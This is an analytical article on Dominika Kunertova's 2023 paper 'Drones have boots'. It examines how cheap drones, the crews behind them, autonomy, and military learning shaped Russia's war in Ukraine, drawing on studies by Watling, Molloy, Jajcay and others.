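# Dominika Kunertova's "Drones have boots" and the lessons of Russia's war in Ukraine

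## The article and the view of drones it disputes

In October 2023 the security scholar Dominika Kunertova published "Drones have boots: Learning from Russia's war in Ukraine" in the journal *Contemporary Security Policy*. A drone here means an uncrewed aircraft flown remotely by a person or partly by software. For about twenty years, scholarship on armed drones had dealt mostly with the large American aircraft used to hunt suspected terrorists in countries such as Afghanistan, Pakistan and Somalia. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies flew drones in greater numbers than in any earlier war, many of them ordinary hobby models. The article is an early scholarly attempt to draw lessons from that war.

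Kunertova is from Slovakia and has a doctorate in political science from the University of Montreal. She worked on NATO's international staff, on strategic foresight in Norfolk, Virginia, and on capability development in Brussels, according to the Atlantic Council's profile of her. By early 2023 she was a senior researcher at ETH Zurich, the Swiss federal institute of technology. The Belfer Center's profile lists her as a research fellow at Harvard for 2025–2026, studying how states use hype about technology as a foreign policy tool. She is also a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington.

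### Kinds of drone

NATO sorts drones by maximum take-off weight. Class I, the small drones, covers those under 150 kg, most of which weigh under 10 kg. Class II runs from 150 to 600 kg, and Class III, the large drones, covers anything heavier. The war in Ukraine has mainly involved Classes I and III, as Kunertova (2023) noted in *The war in Ukraine shows the game-changing effect of drones depends on the game*, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published in February, eight months before "Drones have boots".

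Drones of similar weight can serve different purposes, since some return from their missions and others explode when they reach the target. A loitering munition is a one-way attack drone that can wait over an area before it strikes. A first-person view (FPV) drone is a small, fast drone that a pilot steers using live video, usually into the target. In *Embracing Drone Diversity*, Kunertova (2025) calls FPV drones a homemade version of the loitering munition. Builders add an improvised warhead to commercial parts of the kind used in racing drones. The figures below come from these two papers.

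| Kind | Example | Rough cost | Reach | Typical use in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small reusable drone | DJI Mavic (Chinese) | Hundreds to thousands of dollars | Short | Scouting, guiding artillery, dropping grenades |
| FPV drone | Assembled from commercial parts | Under $500 | Beyond the pilot's line of sight | Tanks, light armor, trenches |
| Short-range loitering munition | Lancet (Russian), Switchblade 300 (American) | Thousands of dollars | Up to about 30 km | Armored vehicles, supply |
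| Long-range one-way drone | Shahed-136 (Iranian) | $20,000 | 2,000 km | Power grid, cities |
| Large drone | Bayraktar TB2 (Turkish) | $2 million | 300 km | Surveillance, strikes behind the front |

The Shahed is hard to place in any such classification. Kunertova counts it among the loitering munitions, but adds in a note that it does not circle in search of a target and so behaves more like a slow, propeller-driven cruise missile.

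### Large drones with and without control of the sky

The American Reaper can stay in the air for up to 40 hours, carries powerful sensors and missiles, and can be operated by a crew on another continent. This suited counterterrorism well. A crew could watch a house or a road for most of a day, wait until it was satisfied about who was there, and fire without putting a soldier at risk. This required air superiority, meaning enough control of the sky to fly without serious enemy interference. Insurgents in Afghanistan or Somalia had few means of bringing down an aircraft at the Reaper's altitude, so its size and cost hardly mattered.

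Nobody had that control over Ukraine. Russia lost nearly a dozen modern fighters and bombers in the first two weeks and soon stopped sending warplanes beyond the front line, according to *How drones change everything and nothing* (2025), by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza. Large drones are easy targets for anti-aircraft missiles there, and they depend on radio and satellite signals that electronic warfare can jam or falsify. They are also expensive to replace, at $2 million each.

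The Bayraktar TB2's record shows how much its success depended on the air defenses it faced. The drone became known in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijan used it against Armenian forces. In her Bulletin article, Kunertova attributes that success to Azerbaijan winning air superiority early and to its drones staying out of range of Armenia's short- and medium-range defenses. In her 2025 paper, she instead credits the TB2 with helping to overwhelm those defenses. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If the drones helped to win control of the air, they depended on it less than the Bulletin article suggests.

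Ukraine had bought up to two dozen TB2s before the invasion. In the first weeks they struck Russian convoys, and Ukrainians wrote songs about them. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Reflecting on One Year of War* attributes much of this early success to Russia's careless deployment of its mobile air defenses, including the medium-range Buk missile system. In April 2022, TB2s also helped sink the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. According to Kunertova, the drones diverted the ship's defenses while Ukrainian Neptune missiles struck it.

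Meduza reports that Ukraine lost almost all its TB2s within months once they met dense medium-range defenses, though the aircraft itself had not changed. Kunertova writes that the army cut their use back to short reconnaissance flights. Russia's large drone, the Orion, also achieved little, partly because sanctions and a weak industrial base kept production small, and Moscow turned to Iran for cheaper drones.

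In *The Ukraine Drone Effect on European Militaries*, Kunertova complains that European governments had spent two decades buying drones for past conflicts. In her view, an enemy can fend off large drones so easily that they make no "independent difference" to an air campaign when neither side controls the air. The word "independent" matters because the *Moskva* episode suggests that a large drone could still be worth having as part of a bigger attack.

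### Air power or ammunition

In the Bulletin article, Kunertova disputes journalists' habit of calling each new type of drone in Ukraine a game changer. She argues that a drone's value depends on its role, and that one that does poorly as an aircraft may do well as ammunition. Some drones extend air power by carrying sensors or missiles. They are supposed to return, so they are judged by whether they can survive in the sky. Others are used like shells and are not expected to return. Commanders judge these by their price, their effect and the number still in stock.

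Kunertova's main example of drones as ammunition is Russia's Shahed campaign in the autumn of 2022. The Shahed flies at about 185 km/h and steers partly by commercial satellite navigation, which can be jammed. Ukraine brought down more than 80 percent of them, using everything from missiles to rifles. Losses on that scale would be ruinous for an air force, but a Shahed costs only about $20,000, compared with about $1 million for a cruise missile. If one Shahed in five gets through, Russia spends about $100,000 for each one that does, a tenth of the price of a cruise missile (which carries a much heavier warhead and may itself be shot down). The Shaheds that got through, together with cruise missiles, destroyed a third of Ukraine's electrical grid within a week and cut off power to four million people.

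Kunertova nonetheless concluded that such cheap drones would have no major military impact on the war. They cannot take ground, they work best against fixed sites, and they need good intelligence to find worthwhile targets. She thought their purpose was terror, for which the loss rate is secondary. This argument is less secure than her figures, because she also observes that the raids used up Ukraine's limited stock of expensive air defense missiles, which helped keep Russian aircraft away from the front. Depleting that stock is a military effect even if the drones never hit military equipment.

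The drones that Kunertova rates most highly also fit poorly into the division between air power and ammunition. They are the small scouts that show soldiers what lies ahead and guide artillery fire. A scout is not ammunition, because its owner wants it back, and it is hardly air power in the usual sense, because an infantry unit flies it low for its own purposes. She places these machines in the "air littoral", a term she takes from Bremer and Grieco for the layer of sky just above the ground forces, up to about 3 km. Cheap drones let many more actors contest that layer, regardless of who controls the sky above it. The air littoral arguably supports her case better than the contrast between air power and ammunition, since it explains how small drones could flourish over the same battlefield where the TB2 could not.

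Her article also records a change in public attitudes. In the 2000s and 2010s, critics denounced armed drones as flying assassination robots, and Germany argued for years over whether to arm its own. After Russia's invasion, Germany decided to arm its Israeli-made Heron drones, and people in Poland, Latvia and Lithuania raised money to buy drones for Ukraine. Export rules had not kept up. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among states to limit the spread of missiles, restricts drones that can fly at least 300 km with a payload of at least 500 kg, and most of the armed drones in Ukraine fall below that line.

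Kunertova's claims rest on less than a year of fighting, as the newest item she cites dates from late January 2023. She drew on published material, including reports by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, daily assessments by the American Institute for the Study of War, and press coverage. The prices, ranges and interception rates she gives are observations, though often secondhand, and the interception rates come from a country at war that had reasons to report success. Her wider judgments are inferences, and some go further than the evidence. For instance, she writes that the number of soldiers dying in firefights confirms that human combat is still central, but she does not give the number, and a count of deaths would not show how many of them a drone had helped cause.

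### "Drones have boots"

"Drones have boots" followed in October. Molloy cites it for several claims in *Drones in Modern Warfare*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre that draws on interviews with 27 Ukrainian and Australian specialists. The account of the article below relies on those citations. Molloy paraphrases the article, so the wording may be Molloy's, and the citations do not give its method, the order of its argument or its conclusion.

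According to Kunertova, earlier scholarship on drone warfare had concentrated on two decades of Western counterterrorism, covering large drones in remote warfare, the effects of drones on international security and stability, and the law and ethics of a foreign policy that relied on them. There is good support for the claim about law and ethics. Archambault (2020), in *A Good Guy with a Drone*, reviewed two 2017 books, one on the legal and ethical implications of drone warfare and the other on its morality and regulation, and described a flurry of interest in drones over the preceding five years.

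The claim is too broad, though, as a description of the whole field. Kunertova's Bulletin article cites a 2016 study by Andrea and Mauro Gilli on the industrial and organizational obstacles to the spread of drones, and a 2022 article on whether drones have revolutionized war. Small armed drones were already known, too. Molloy recalls that the Islamic State group was dropping grenades from commercial models in Mosul in 2016. A fairer complaint is about proportion, because most of the cases come from wars in which one side controls the air and flies a few costly aircraft from far away. Those cases readily raise questions about who may lawfully be killed and how distance affects the person who kills, but seldom about how many drones an army can lose each month.

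Molloy also takes from the article the claim that drone warfare has become less a matter of technical sophistication than of fielding cheap drones in large numbers. Both armies did use great numbers of drones, but the idea that numbers now matter more than quality is an inference from one war. Kunertova had qualified a similar statement in February, saying that it holds especially when a conflict turns into a war of attrition, in which each side tries to wear the other down at the lowest cost to itself. Other qualities might matter more in a short war or a war at sea.

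Molloy also cites the article for the view that defense against drones needs several layers, combining weapons that destroy them with measures such as jamming. According to the Bulletin article, a jammer reaches 10 km at best, so an army would have to spread jammers across the whole theater, and jamming may not affect drones that navigate on their own. Missiles reach farther but can cost far more than the drones they shoot down. An enemy with enough cheap drones will exploit the weaknesses of either method used alone.

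Another citation is harder to reconcile with what Kunertova wrote elsewhere. Molloy cites "Drones have boots" for the statement that drones had never before had such a decisive effect on an adversary. Eight months earlier, Kunertova had called drones "hardly a decisive war-winning capability". Both statements could be true, since drones could have a more decisive effect than ever before and still not win a war, but the earlier one is more cautious and in her own words.

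FPV drones, which would come to symbolize the war, were still new in October 2023, about twenty months after it began. A member of the Magyar Birds, a Ukrainian drone unit, told Molloy that the unit first launched them in 2023 and that around Bakhmut they flew no more than 2 km. The Bulletin article has no separate category for FPV drones. Evidence from that period therefore covers scouts, grenade droppers and Shaheds much more fully than massed FPV attacks.

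The title most likely plays on "boots on the ground", the phrase for sending in soldiers. In the counterterrorism years, much of the appeal of drones was that they let a government strike without sending any. The small drones over Ukraine belong largely to land forces, and soldiers close to the fighting often fly them. Kunertova had already made the underlying point in February, when she wrote that mastering a new weapon takes both technical know-how and the ability to fit it into the way an army fights. She added that the farther a drone has to reach, the more it depends on good intelligence and communications.

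## What people and units do to make a drone work

In her 2025 paper for King's College London, Kunertova cites "Drones have boots" for the claim that drone warfare has become less remote and less reliant on high-end technology. Both changes make people more important, because a crew near the front needs transport, cover and supplies, and a cheap drone needs someone to repair it and work around its faults. In the same paper, she writes that drones on the battlefield still require operators, technicians, data analysts, communications specialists, software engineers and troops to protect them. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025), writing about Ukraine's armed forces, also argue that the crew behind an "unmanned" aircraft deserves attention in its own right.

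One way to check the claim is to compare cases where the drones are similar but the people and units around them differ. Several such cases come from artillery.

### One artillery mission

Kunertova rates correcting artillery fire as the most valuable use of drones. Before takeoff on such a mission, electronic warfare specialists survey the radio signals along the route, and planners use the survey to choose a flight path. Without it, the crew may lose a drone to jammers they didn't know about.

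A team then has to get close enough to launch. Watling (2024), in *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces*, describes traveling in June 2022 with a Ukrainian reconnaissance unit that wanted a camera over Russian positions. Eight people took a convoy into no-man's-land, set up a communications array and held their position for several hours. Some guarded the others, since an operator looking into goggles or at a screen sees little of what is happening nearby.

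Once the drone is over the target area, someone has to interpret its pictures. Watling and Reynolds (2022), in *Ukraine at War*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), report that Russian gunners built dummy batteries out of one real gun and several wrecks to draw Ukrainian fire. If an analyst mistakes the wrecks for working guns, Ukrainian artillery wastes shells on them.

The target's position must then reach the guns. Ukrainian units use software for this, including Delta, which gives them a shared picture of the battlefield, and GIS Arta, which supports artillery fire. Thousands of terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, help carry the messages. Kunertova notes that SpaceX did not let Ukraine use Starlink over Crimea, so a private company could interrupt these messages there.

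Russian units often had trouble at this stage, and better drones would not have solved their problems. Their army had planned a network to send target data in real time to whichever guns could use it. By the summer of 2022, according to Watling and Reynolds, casualties had left fewer people who knew the system, and secure radios were scarce. Some gunners fell back on unencrypted radio or mobile phones. Control of the guns moved up to senior officers whose staffs could work the software, and fire came more slowly. Ukrainian troops also saw Russian crews fire laser-guided shells with nobody pointing a laser at the target.

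Even with the target's exact position, the gun crew has to solve what artillery officers call the gunnery problem. Sam Cranny-Evans explains in RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine* that the crew needs to know the weather along the shell's path, where its own gun stands and points, how warm the ammunition is and how worn the barrel is. Good data allow it to hit the target area with its first rounds. Otherwise the battery fires a few rounds, the drone operator reports how far left, right, short or long they fell, and the gunners adjust. If the drone can stay overhead, they can follow a moving target this way.

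Even well-aimed shells scatter, so the guns also need many of them. Soviet tables prescribed 600 rounds from twelve howitzers against infantry spread over 33 hectares. In mid-2022 Russia was firing about 20,000 shells of 152 mm a day and Ukraine about 6,000. Correcting fire by drone was valuable to Ukraine because it saved shells, but a drone crew could still find more targets than the guns had shells to engage.

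Finally, someone has to judge whether a strike disabled its target. A Ukrainian officer told Cranny-Evans about seeing the same gun "destroyed" several times in online videos, although it still worked. Those videos showed strikes by the Lancet, a loitering munition, but a drone crew watching smoke rise after an artillery strike could make the same mistake and leave the gun in working order.

### The targeting cycle

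In her Bulletin article, Kunertova writes that small drones shortened the targeting cycle, the time from detecting a target to striking it and checking the result, from about half an hour to between three and five minutes. She cites Watling and Reynolds, but their figures compare two ways the Russian army found targets during the same months, not a change over time. Ukrainian artillery crews told them that Russian guns could fire accurately three to five minutes after a drone identified a target. When the Russians instead located a target by its radio signals, by sound or by artillery radar, they needed about half an hour and the fire was inaccurate.

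The original comparison includes accuracy, and in that respect is better for drones than Kunertova's summary. But it has limits that the summary leaves out. The crews who gave the figures were the ones under fire, so they knew when shells landed but presumably had to infer when and how the Russians had spotted them. Their timings start once the drone has identified the target, so they exclude the search, the journey to the launch site and the damage check.

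Watling and Reynolds found that Russian units only occasionally succeeded in connecting drones, electronic reconnaissance and guns, so a three-minute response was not normal even with a drone overhead. Cranny-Evans reports response times of three minutes when the system works and thirty in other cases, and says Russian fire against Ukrainian guns was very fast when radar and drones worked together. Three minutes is also close to the physical limit. A shell takes 75 seconds to fly 25 km, which leaves 105 seconds for people to pass on the position, aim and fire.

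Drones that strike targets themselves are slower than mortars. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas region. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he puts the time from request to strike at about 15 minutes in the best conditions. A well-trained mortar crew needs less than five.

### The people and supplies behind the pilot

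Watling's party of eight included an operator, a technician, a communications specialist and soldiers to protect them. Electronic warfare staff also surveyed the route and analysts studied the pictures, so the mission needed more than eight people in all. This was a single demanding mission with a sophisticated drone, not an average for drones in Ukraine. A quadcopter used to look over the next tree line should need fewer people.

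The number of people needed to operate large American drones and use their intelligence grew in a similar way. A Reaper needs a pilot and a sensor operator, with three or four crews taking turns on a long mission, and at first this seemed to save personnel. But the aircraft could gather far more imagery and radio intercepts than its crews could examine. Watling writes that by the 2010s, as many as 150 people could be involved in keeping one Reaper on watch and using what it collected. The extra people produced intelligence that nobody had before, so the growth was not simply waste. Automated analysis has since reduced the number, though it remains well above what earlier aerial reconnaissance required.

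The basic Ukrainian course for FPV pilots lasts about five weeks, but most of the pilots Jajcay met had learned on the job, and becoming highly proficient can take months. FPV drones have a racing design that makes them agile but unstable, and they cannot really hover. Builders leave out the compass and satellite receiver to keep the drones cheap, so a navigator watches the video, compares it with pictures from other drones and tells the pilot where to go. Even experienced pilots hit trees and power lines.

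Russia targets the crews themselves. According to Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, Russian forces locate Ukrainian pilots and strike them with artillery, glide bombs and drones to push them back from the front, so that Ukrainian drones cover less ground behind Russian lines. Small groups of Russian infantry also slip between Ukrainian positions, forcing Ukrainian crews to search for them and reveal their own locations. Forces News, reporting on a RUSI study more than four years into the war, names the Rubicon Centre as one of the Russian units that hunt drone operators. This effort suggests that Russian commanders think a trained crew is harder to replace than its drones.

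Pilots need software support as well as flying skill, because a drone's radio signals can also expose its crew. Kunertova recounts how Russian troops used a detection system called AeroScope against Ukrainians flying DJI Mavics, until Ukrainian programmers wrote an update that hid the drones from it.

Drones that reach a team are not always usable. About a quarter of the FPV drones in Jajcay's account had a fault that prevented takeoff, usually in the radio receiver or video transmitter. Crews could fix some with new software and stripped many others for parts. A single unit might receive drones from many workshops that each built them differently. Batteries died in flight, and cold weather shortens their life further. Night-vision models cost twice as much and were scarce, although winter nights in Ukraine last 14 hours.

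### What a successful strike costs

The price of an FPV drone says little about the price of a hit, because many sorties fail. A simple estimate is:

cost per successful strike = price per drone ÷ share of sorties that succeed

Jajcay's team spent about $500 in materiel on each sortie, and 43 percent of its sorties hit the intended target with a working warhead, so each successful strike cost about $1,160 ($500 ÷ 0.43). Kunertova reports that intense jamming can reduce the success rate of FPV drones to between 30 and 50 percent. At the same price per sortie, a successful strike would then cost roughly $1,000 to $1,670. Jajcay's success rate falls to 20 to 30 percent when it includes missions that the team declined because of weather, faults or jamming. The calculation excludes those missions because they used up no drones, but the commanders who requested them still did not get their strikes.

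Jajcay's figures also show where sorties went wrong. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the other rows, and the right-hand column is inferred from Jajcay's account.

| Outcome | Share of sorties | What might improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Hit, warhead exploded | 43% | |
| Enemy jamming | 31% | Better radios, radio surveys, commanders who wait |
| Hit, warhead failed | About 10% | Quality control |
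| Interference from another drone, friendly or hostile | At least 3% | Coordination of frequencies, if both drones are friendly |
| Own side's jamming, without warning | About 3% | Warning from the jammer crews |
| Crashes, misses, dead batteries and other causes | About 10% | Training, better parts |

These numbers only partly support Kunertova. Poor Ukrainian coordination clearly accounts for only about three in a hundred sorties, the ones that Ukrainian jammers brought down without warning. It may also explain some of the losses to interference from other drones, but those drones could have been Russian or Ukrainian. Enemy jamming accounts for 31 in a hundred, and much of that is due to the technical weakness of cheap analog radios. Jajcay blames commanders for part of it, since they sometimes insisted on flying when enemy jammers were almost certainly on. The losses to enemy jamming therefore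 reflect both the equipment and how people used it, and the data cannot separate the two.

If crews had to write off every faulty drone, the cost would rise to $500 ÷ (0.75 × 0.43), or about $1,550, although repairs and salvaged parts would reduce it. The calculation also leaves out wages, training, vehicles and the scout drone that finds the target.

It also counts every hit as equally useful. The team flew most of its sorties against targets that a mortar or a reusable drone had already struck. Jajcay estimates that at most one sortie in ten was a precision strike of the kind FPV drones are meant for, which puts the cost of each such strike at $5,000 or more. Commanders could have got better value from the same drones by saving them for precision strikes.

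Whether a mortar would have been cheaper than the FPV drone depends heavily on the price of a shell. Jajcay puts it below $100, so a mortar could use eleven shells per hit and still cost less. Kunertova cites about $600 for a basic American round, and at that price the mortar would have to hit with its first shot to be cheaper. Neither gives the number of shells a mortar crew needs per hit, so it remains unclear which weapon would have cost less.

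Fiber-optic drones, which trail a cable instead of using radio, avoid jamming but do not necessarily lower the cost of each hit. With 10 km of cable, they cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled model. If every sortie Jajcay's team lost to jamming or interference had instead succeeded, the success rate would have been 80 percent, and each hit would have cost about $1,250, slightly more than with radio-controlled drones. Crews would, however, be able to strike in places where radio drones cannot fly at all. The cable can snag, and several pilots Jajcay spoke to resisted using it.

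Jajcay's percentages come from one team in one heavily jammed sector, so they cannot establish a rate for the whole front, and Jajcay does not say how many sorties they cover. Planners need a range of estimates instead of a single rate. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) takes this approach, simulating campaigns against weaker and equal opponents to estimate how many drones an army would need and what they would cost.

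### Autonomy

Software that did the crew's work would seriously challenge Kunertova's argument. Autonomy can mean that a drone navigates by itself, completes its final approach without a pilot or selects its own target, and progress on one does not guarantee progress on the others.

There is a strong case for automating navigation and the final approach so that drones don't depend on a radio link. Jamming and interference together ended about 37 percent of the sorties in Jajcay's account. Ukraine's government has encouraged work on this automation since September 2023. In her 2025 paper, Kunertova expects autonomous navigation to counter electronic warfare. She adds that older "fire-and-forget" guidance does not work well against moving targets, which is why developers want drones that can recognize targets.

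Target selection was less advanced when she wrote. Her main example is Ukraine's Saker drone, which could find and lock onto a target but needed a person to confirm the choice. She found artificial intelligence more useful at headquarters than on the drone. Ukraine's Griselda system, for instance, gathers intelligence for the software that artillery crews use, and Israel's Lavender sifts data to find targets for air strikes. Such systems speed up the work of the people around a weapon.

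Kunertova gives several reasons to doubt that software will soon choose targets reliably. Small changes to an image can make a system misclassify it. Reliable training data from war is scarce, and an enemy will try to deceive the software. A system may also recognize a pattern without understanding the situation around it. The paper dates from April 2025, and its doubts about image recognition are the most likely to be out of date. Deception is a more lasting problem, since the enemy can respond to each improvement.

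Keeping a person in charge is difficult because the operator may have only a few seconds to decide once the software has identified a target. Some people also trust a machine despite its mistakes, while others distrust it so much that they ignore it when it is right. Kunertova concludes that soldiers working with autonomous drones will need training for this, so automation would change the skills operators need before it made operators unnecessary.

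The Ukrainian company Swarmer was developing software called Styx that would let one operator command a whole network of drones. Kunertova described it as still to come, and wrote that swarms had not proved crucial in Ukraine, whereas gradual improvements to cheap drones had.

Even if such software works well, the number of drones per operator is a poor guide to the number of people involved. The drone that Watling saw in June 2022 was already autonomous, and eight people still went out with it. If one operator in that party could run four drones, the technician would have four aircraft to maintain and the analysts four sets of pictures to examine, unless software took over some of their work too. The guards would still have only one launch site to protect. The number of people per drone would fall, but by much less than the ratio of one operator to four drones suggests.

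Assaults that armies describe as fully uncrewed also need people. Watling gives the example of a 12-person infantry squad, divided into three teams, that receives a small drone and a tracked robot with a machine gun. Two teams stay as they were, because the robot cannot storm a trench, climb into a building or deal with prisoners. The third can let the robot do the shooting, but someone has to supervise it, and neither that person nor the drone pilot should be alone on a battlefield. The squad also needs mechanics, software specialists and a recovery vehicle with its own crew behind it. In trials, Watling saw robots get stuck at a farm gate and keep shooting at targets they had already killed.

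An army could attack without sending soldiers across open ground in the first wave, which would expose fewer of them to fire. The attack would still involve pilots, the robots' controllers and mechanics, analysts, and the infantry who came forward to hold the position.

Watling's argument is stronger against the idea that drones let an army shrink than against the idea that they let each soldier achieve more. He accepts that the squad with the robot might be much more lethal than the one without it. He also thinks two people could oversee the firing of a whole platoon of antitank robots, though others would have to maintain the machines and take turns on watch. An army that is short of soldiers might reasonably accept that extra work in exchange for more firepower per soldier.

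By 2025, Watling reports, Ukraine's drones were hitting Russian forces throughout a belt about 30 km deep and partly making up for shortages of infantry and other weapons. But small Russian groups could pass through gaps in the thin infantry line, and Russia found it easier to prepare against an opponent that relied on fewer kinds of weapon. Kasapoglu, writing for the Hudson Institute, expects future wars to favor whichever side can process information and strike faster, and he argues that NATO members will need battle networks, industrial capacity and adaptable institutions as well as drones.

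## How armed forces learn from the war

"Drones have boots" is subtitled "Learning from Russia's war in Ukraine". Judging by later citations, its lessons for outsiders include the value of cheap drones in large numbers and the need for layered defenses. Molloy builds on the article, writing that the war is revealing lessons the existing literature missed.

Kunertova has also written about how outsiders may misread the war. *Learning the Right Lessons* (2025) warns that drones do not guarantee strategic victory and are harder to use effectively than technology enthusiasts suggest. Her paper for King's College London from the same year says that managing expectations may be the hardest part of learning. Drones can wear down an enemy and slow an offensive, but they cannot retake territory or replace squadrons of crewed aircraft. A government that cut its artillery to pay for drones would probably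 have drawn the wrong lesson.

To learn from the war, armed forces need programmers and trained crews as well as the drones Ukraine uses, because the drones soon go out of date. Kunertova reports that the software in a Ukrainian drone works for about two weeks before Russia adapts its countermeasures. Western defense ministries can take more than a year to adopt a software update, long enough for about 26 such adaptations. Their innovation agencies can cut the delay to three months, or about six adaptations.

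### Armies that fight and armies that watch

Armies at war adapt by changing their tactics, equipment, training or organization in response to the fighting. They find out quickly whether a change works. For example, a crew that loses three drones over the same field knows that something is wrong. An army that only observes the war has to rely on reports, decide which of them apply to it, and test its conclusions in exercises. It can keep a mistaken lesson for years without suffering the consequences.

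Observers also see only part of the evidence. *Ukraine's Drone Ecosystem and the Defence of Europe* (Matlack, Schwartz and Gill, 2025) cites two interviewees who said Kyiv's official policy is to share its full operational lessons after the war. It also cites a journalist's finding that the lessons-learned division of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had no working group devoted solely to Ukraine. By October 2025, NATO's Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre was leading an effort to keep the alliance up to date and support Ukraine, according to Defense One (2025). But Molloy's follow-up study, *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, which covers the war up to June 2026, still found learning across nations "largely unstructured and fragmented".

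### From volunteers to the Unmanned Systems Forces

Ukraine began adapting well before 2022. In 2014, IT enthusiasts and volunteers from the Maidan protests founded Aerorozvidka, a drone group that the armed forces later absorbed, according to the Center for Maritime Strategy. A soldier told Molloy that by 2016 troops in the Donbas were experimenting with drones from volunteers. The army as a whole still regarded drones as toys when the full-scale invasion began. Within weeks, civilians with technical skills had raised money online and set up workshops to adapt commercial models for the front, according to an article from King's College London.

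In August 2022, mobilized men in the Territorial Defence Forces formed the Magyar Birds, which Molloy calls the first separate drone unit in Ukraine's armed forces. They started with the DJI Mavic and told other pilots which methods worked. Drone units elsewhere also grew informally. A non-commissioned officer told Matlack and colleagues that one company had a single drone pilot in the winter of 2023, and that by the fall of 2024 five battalions had 300, largely through their own efforts. This comparison somewhat overstates the growth, since five battalions are much larger than one company.

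The state followed with money, rules and a new organization. A law cut the time needed to acquire new Ukrainian-made drones from two years to several days. In September 2024, the Unmanned Systems Forces became a separate branch of the armed forces under Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who also became a deputy to the commander-in-chief. Molloy calls it the first such branch in the world. The army, which previously had no formal specialty for drone operators, now has several, each for operating or supporting particular types of drone.

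Brigades kept their own drone units and gained more freedom to run them. From October 2024, brigade commanders could recruit directly, and in January 2025 the defense ministry announced about $60 million for brigades to spend on the drones that best suited their missions. At $500 each, that would have bought 120,000 FPV drones. Molloy puts average Ukrainian use in 2025 at more than 200,000 a month, so the money would have covered less than three weeks of use.

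### From the front to the workshop

Much of the evidence on how soldiers and manufacturers work together comes from interviews. Molloy's first study, which ended in June 2024, had 27 participants, of whom 16 lived in Australia and 11 in Ukraine. More than half worked in industry. The second study had 38 participants, including Ukrainian front-line soldiers, drone makers and Australian officials. Matlack and colleagues interviewed 12 people in Kyiv in the third quarter of 2024, having first approached them through the London School of Economics' networks. Only two were serving soldiers, and the others included drone instructors, a volunteer pilot, political advisers and a businessperson.

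*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), combines interviews from trips to Ukraine with published material. Some companies declined to take part or to share technical data. For its estimate that drones cause more than 70 percent of front-line casualties, the study cites an interview with the commander of one drone platoon. All these studies are useful on how pilots and builders deal with each other, but they are less reliable on how well Ukraine's system performs overall, because many of their interviewees make drones, fly them or teach others to.

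A change to a drone usually begins when pilots find that something no longer works. They tell builders or instructors, often in a group chat, and together they look for a solution. Volunteers study captured Russian drones in private workshops. The builders then alter a part or the software, and the unit tests the new version. Soldiers can make some changes themselves because FPV drones are simple. Instructors who visit the front bring what they learn back to the drone schools. The defense ministry had approved more than 30 of these schools by November 2024.

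In 2023, FPV drones mainly used two radio bands, at 868 and 915 MHz. By 2025, they operated anywhere from about 300 to 1,200 MHz, and Molloy reports that there were too few jammers along the front to cover that range. Drone builders also began replacing analog video, which anyone with a receiver on the right frequency could watch, with digital links that hop between frequencies.

How long an advantage lasts depends on what has changed:

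| Change | Time it takes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Russia counters the software in a Ukrainian drone | About two weeks | Kunertova |
| Ukraine solves a problem with a drone | Often weeks | Matlack and colleagues |
| Ukraine develops a new prototype | Two to three months, down from three to five years | Matlack and colleagues |
| Russia catches up with a Ukrainian innovation | Often three to four months | Matlack and colleagues |
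| A Western ministry adopts a software update | Three months to more than a year | Kunertova |

The estimate of how quickly Russia catches up comes from a single adviser to the Ukrainian government. If it is right, a new design takes almost as long to develop as its advantage lasts, so Ukraine has to start on the next one before the current one reaches the front. However, a volunteer pilot told Matlack and colleagues that outdated models were still useful in sectors where Russian resistance was weaker.

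This speed makes it hard to standardize. By 2024, Ukraine's defense ministry had adopted more than 300 models of drone, according to Molloy. Small workshops build drones more slowly than large factories but are less tempting targets for Russian missiles. Soldering one FPV drone by hand takes up to 45 minutes, so a unit that needs 300 a week depends on up to 225 hours of soldering. Manufacturers have since begun to settle on standard designs with interchangeable parts.

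Drone production has still grown enormously. Molloy reports that seven companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022 and that more than 500 companies made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. That is a 900-fold increase, although Molloy gives it as 900 percent. Funding now limits production more than factory capacity does, since Kostiuk and colleagues estimate that the government can afford only about a third of what the country's arms industry could produce.

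### Russia's response

Russia first answered Ukraine's small drones with jammers mounted on trucks. Ukrainian crews added amplifiers, remote antennas and second batteries, and by the fall of 2022 they had extended the Mavic's range to 10.5 km. During 2023, jammers shrank from multi-ton vehicles to devices weighing 1 to 30 kg.

One of Russia's strengths is scaling up production, as it did with fiber-optic drones, which cannot be jammed. Kostiuk and colleagues write that Ukraine experimented with these drones from 2022 but struggled to produce enough. Russia saw the technology and expanded production from November 2024. Russian crews have also used the Molniya, a fixed-wing drone, to carry a smaller FPV drone toward its target and release it there.

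An analysis published by the Atlantic Council describes Russia's army as able to learn, though it credits Russia with no major technological breakthrough. It urges Ukraine to copy parts of Rubicon, the centralized Russian organization whose units hunt drone crews. It argues that Ukraine should train more people, share front-line experience more systematically and give its own units what they need to hunt Russian operators.

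This advice complicates the common picture of an inventive, decentralized Ukraine facing a rigid Russia. Informal networks can try many ideas quickly, but a unit in one sector may never hear what worked in another. A central organization can supply one design to the whole army, though it may choose a bad one. Ukraine is trying to get the advantages of both through its separate drone branch and its brigade budgets.

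### What Western forces have changed

The five challenges in Kunertova's April 2025 paper are procurement, work with new suppliers, safe operation, air defense and artificial intelligence. She judged Western reforms modest at that point. US Army leaders doubted they needed a separate drone branch and expected every formation to fly drones and defend itself against them. Germany, however, was considering a drone branch like Ukraine's.

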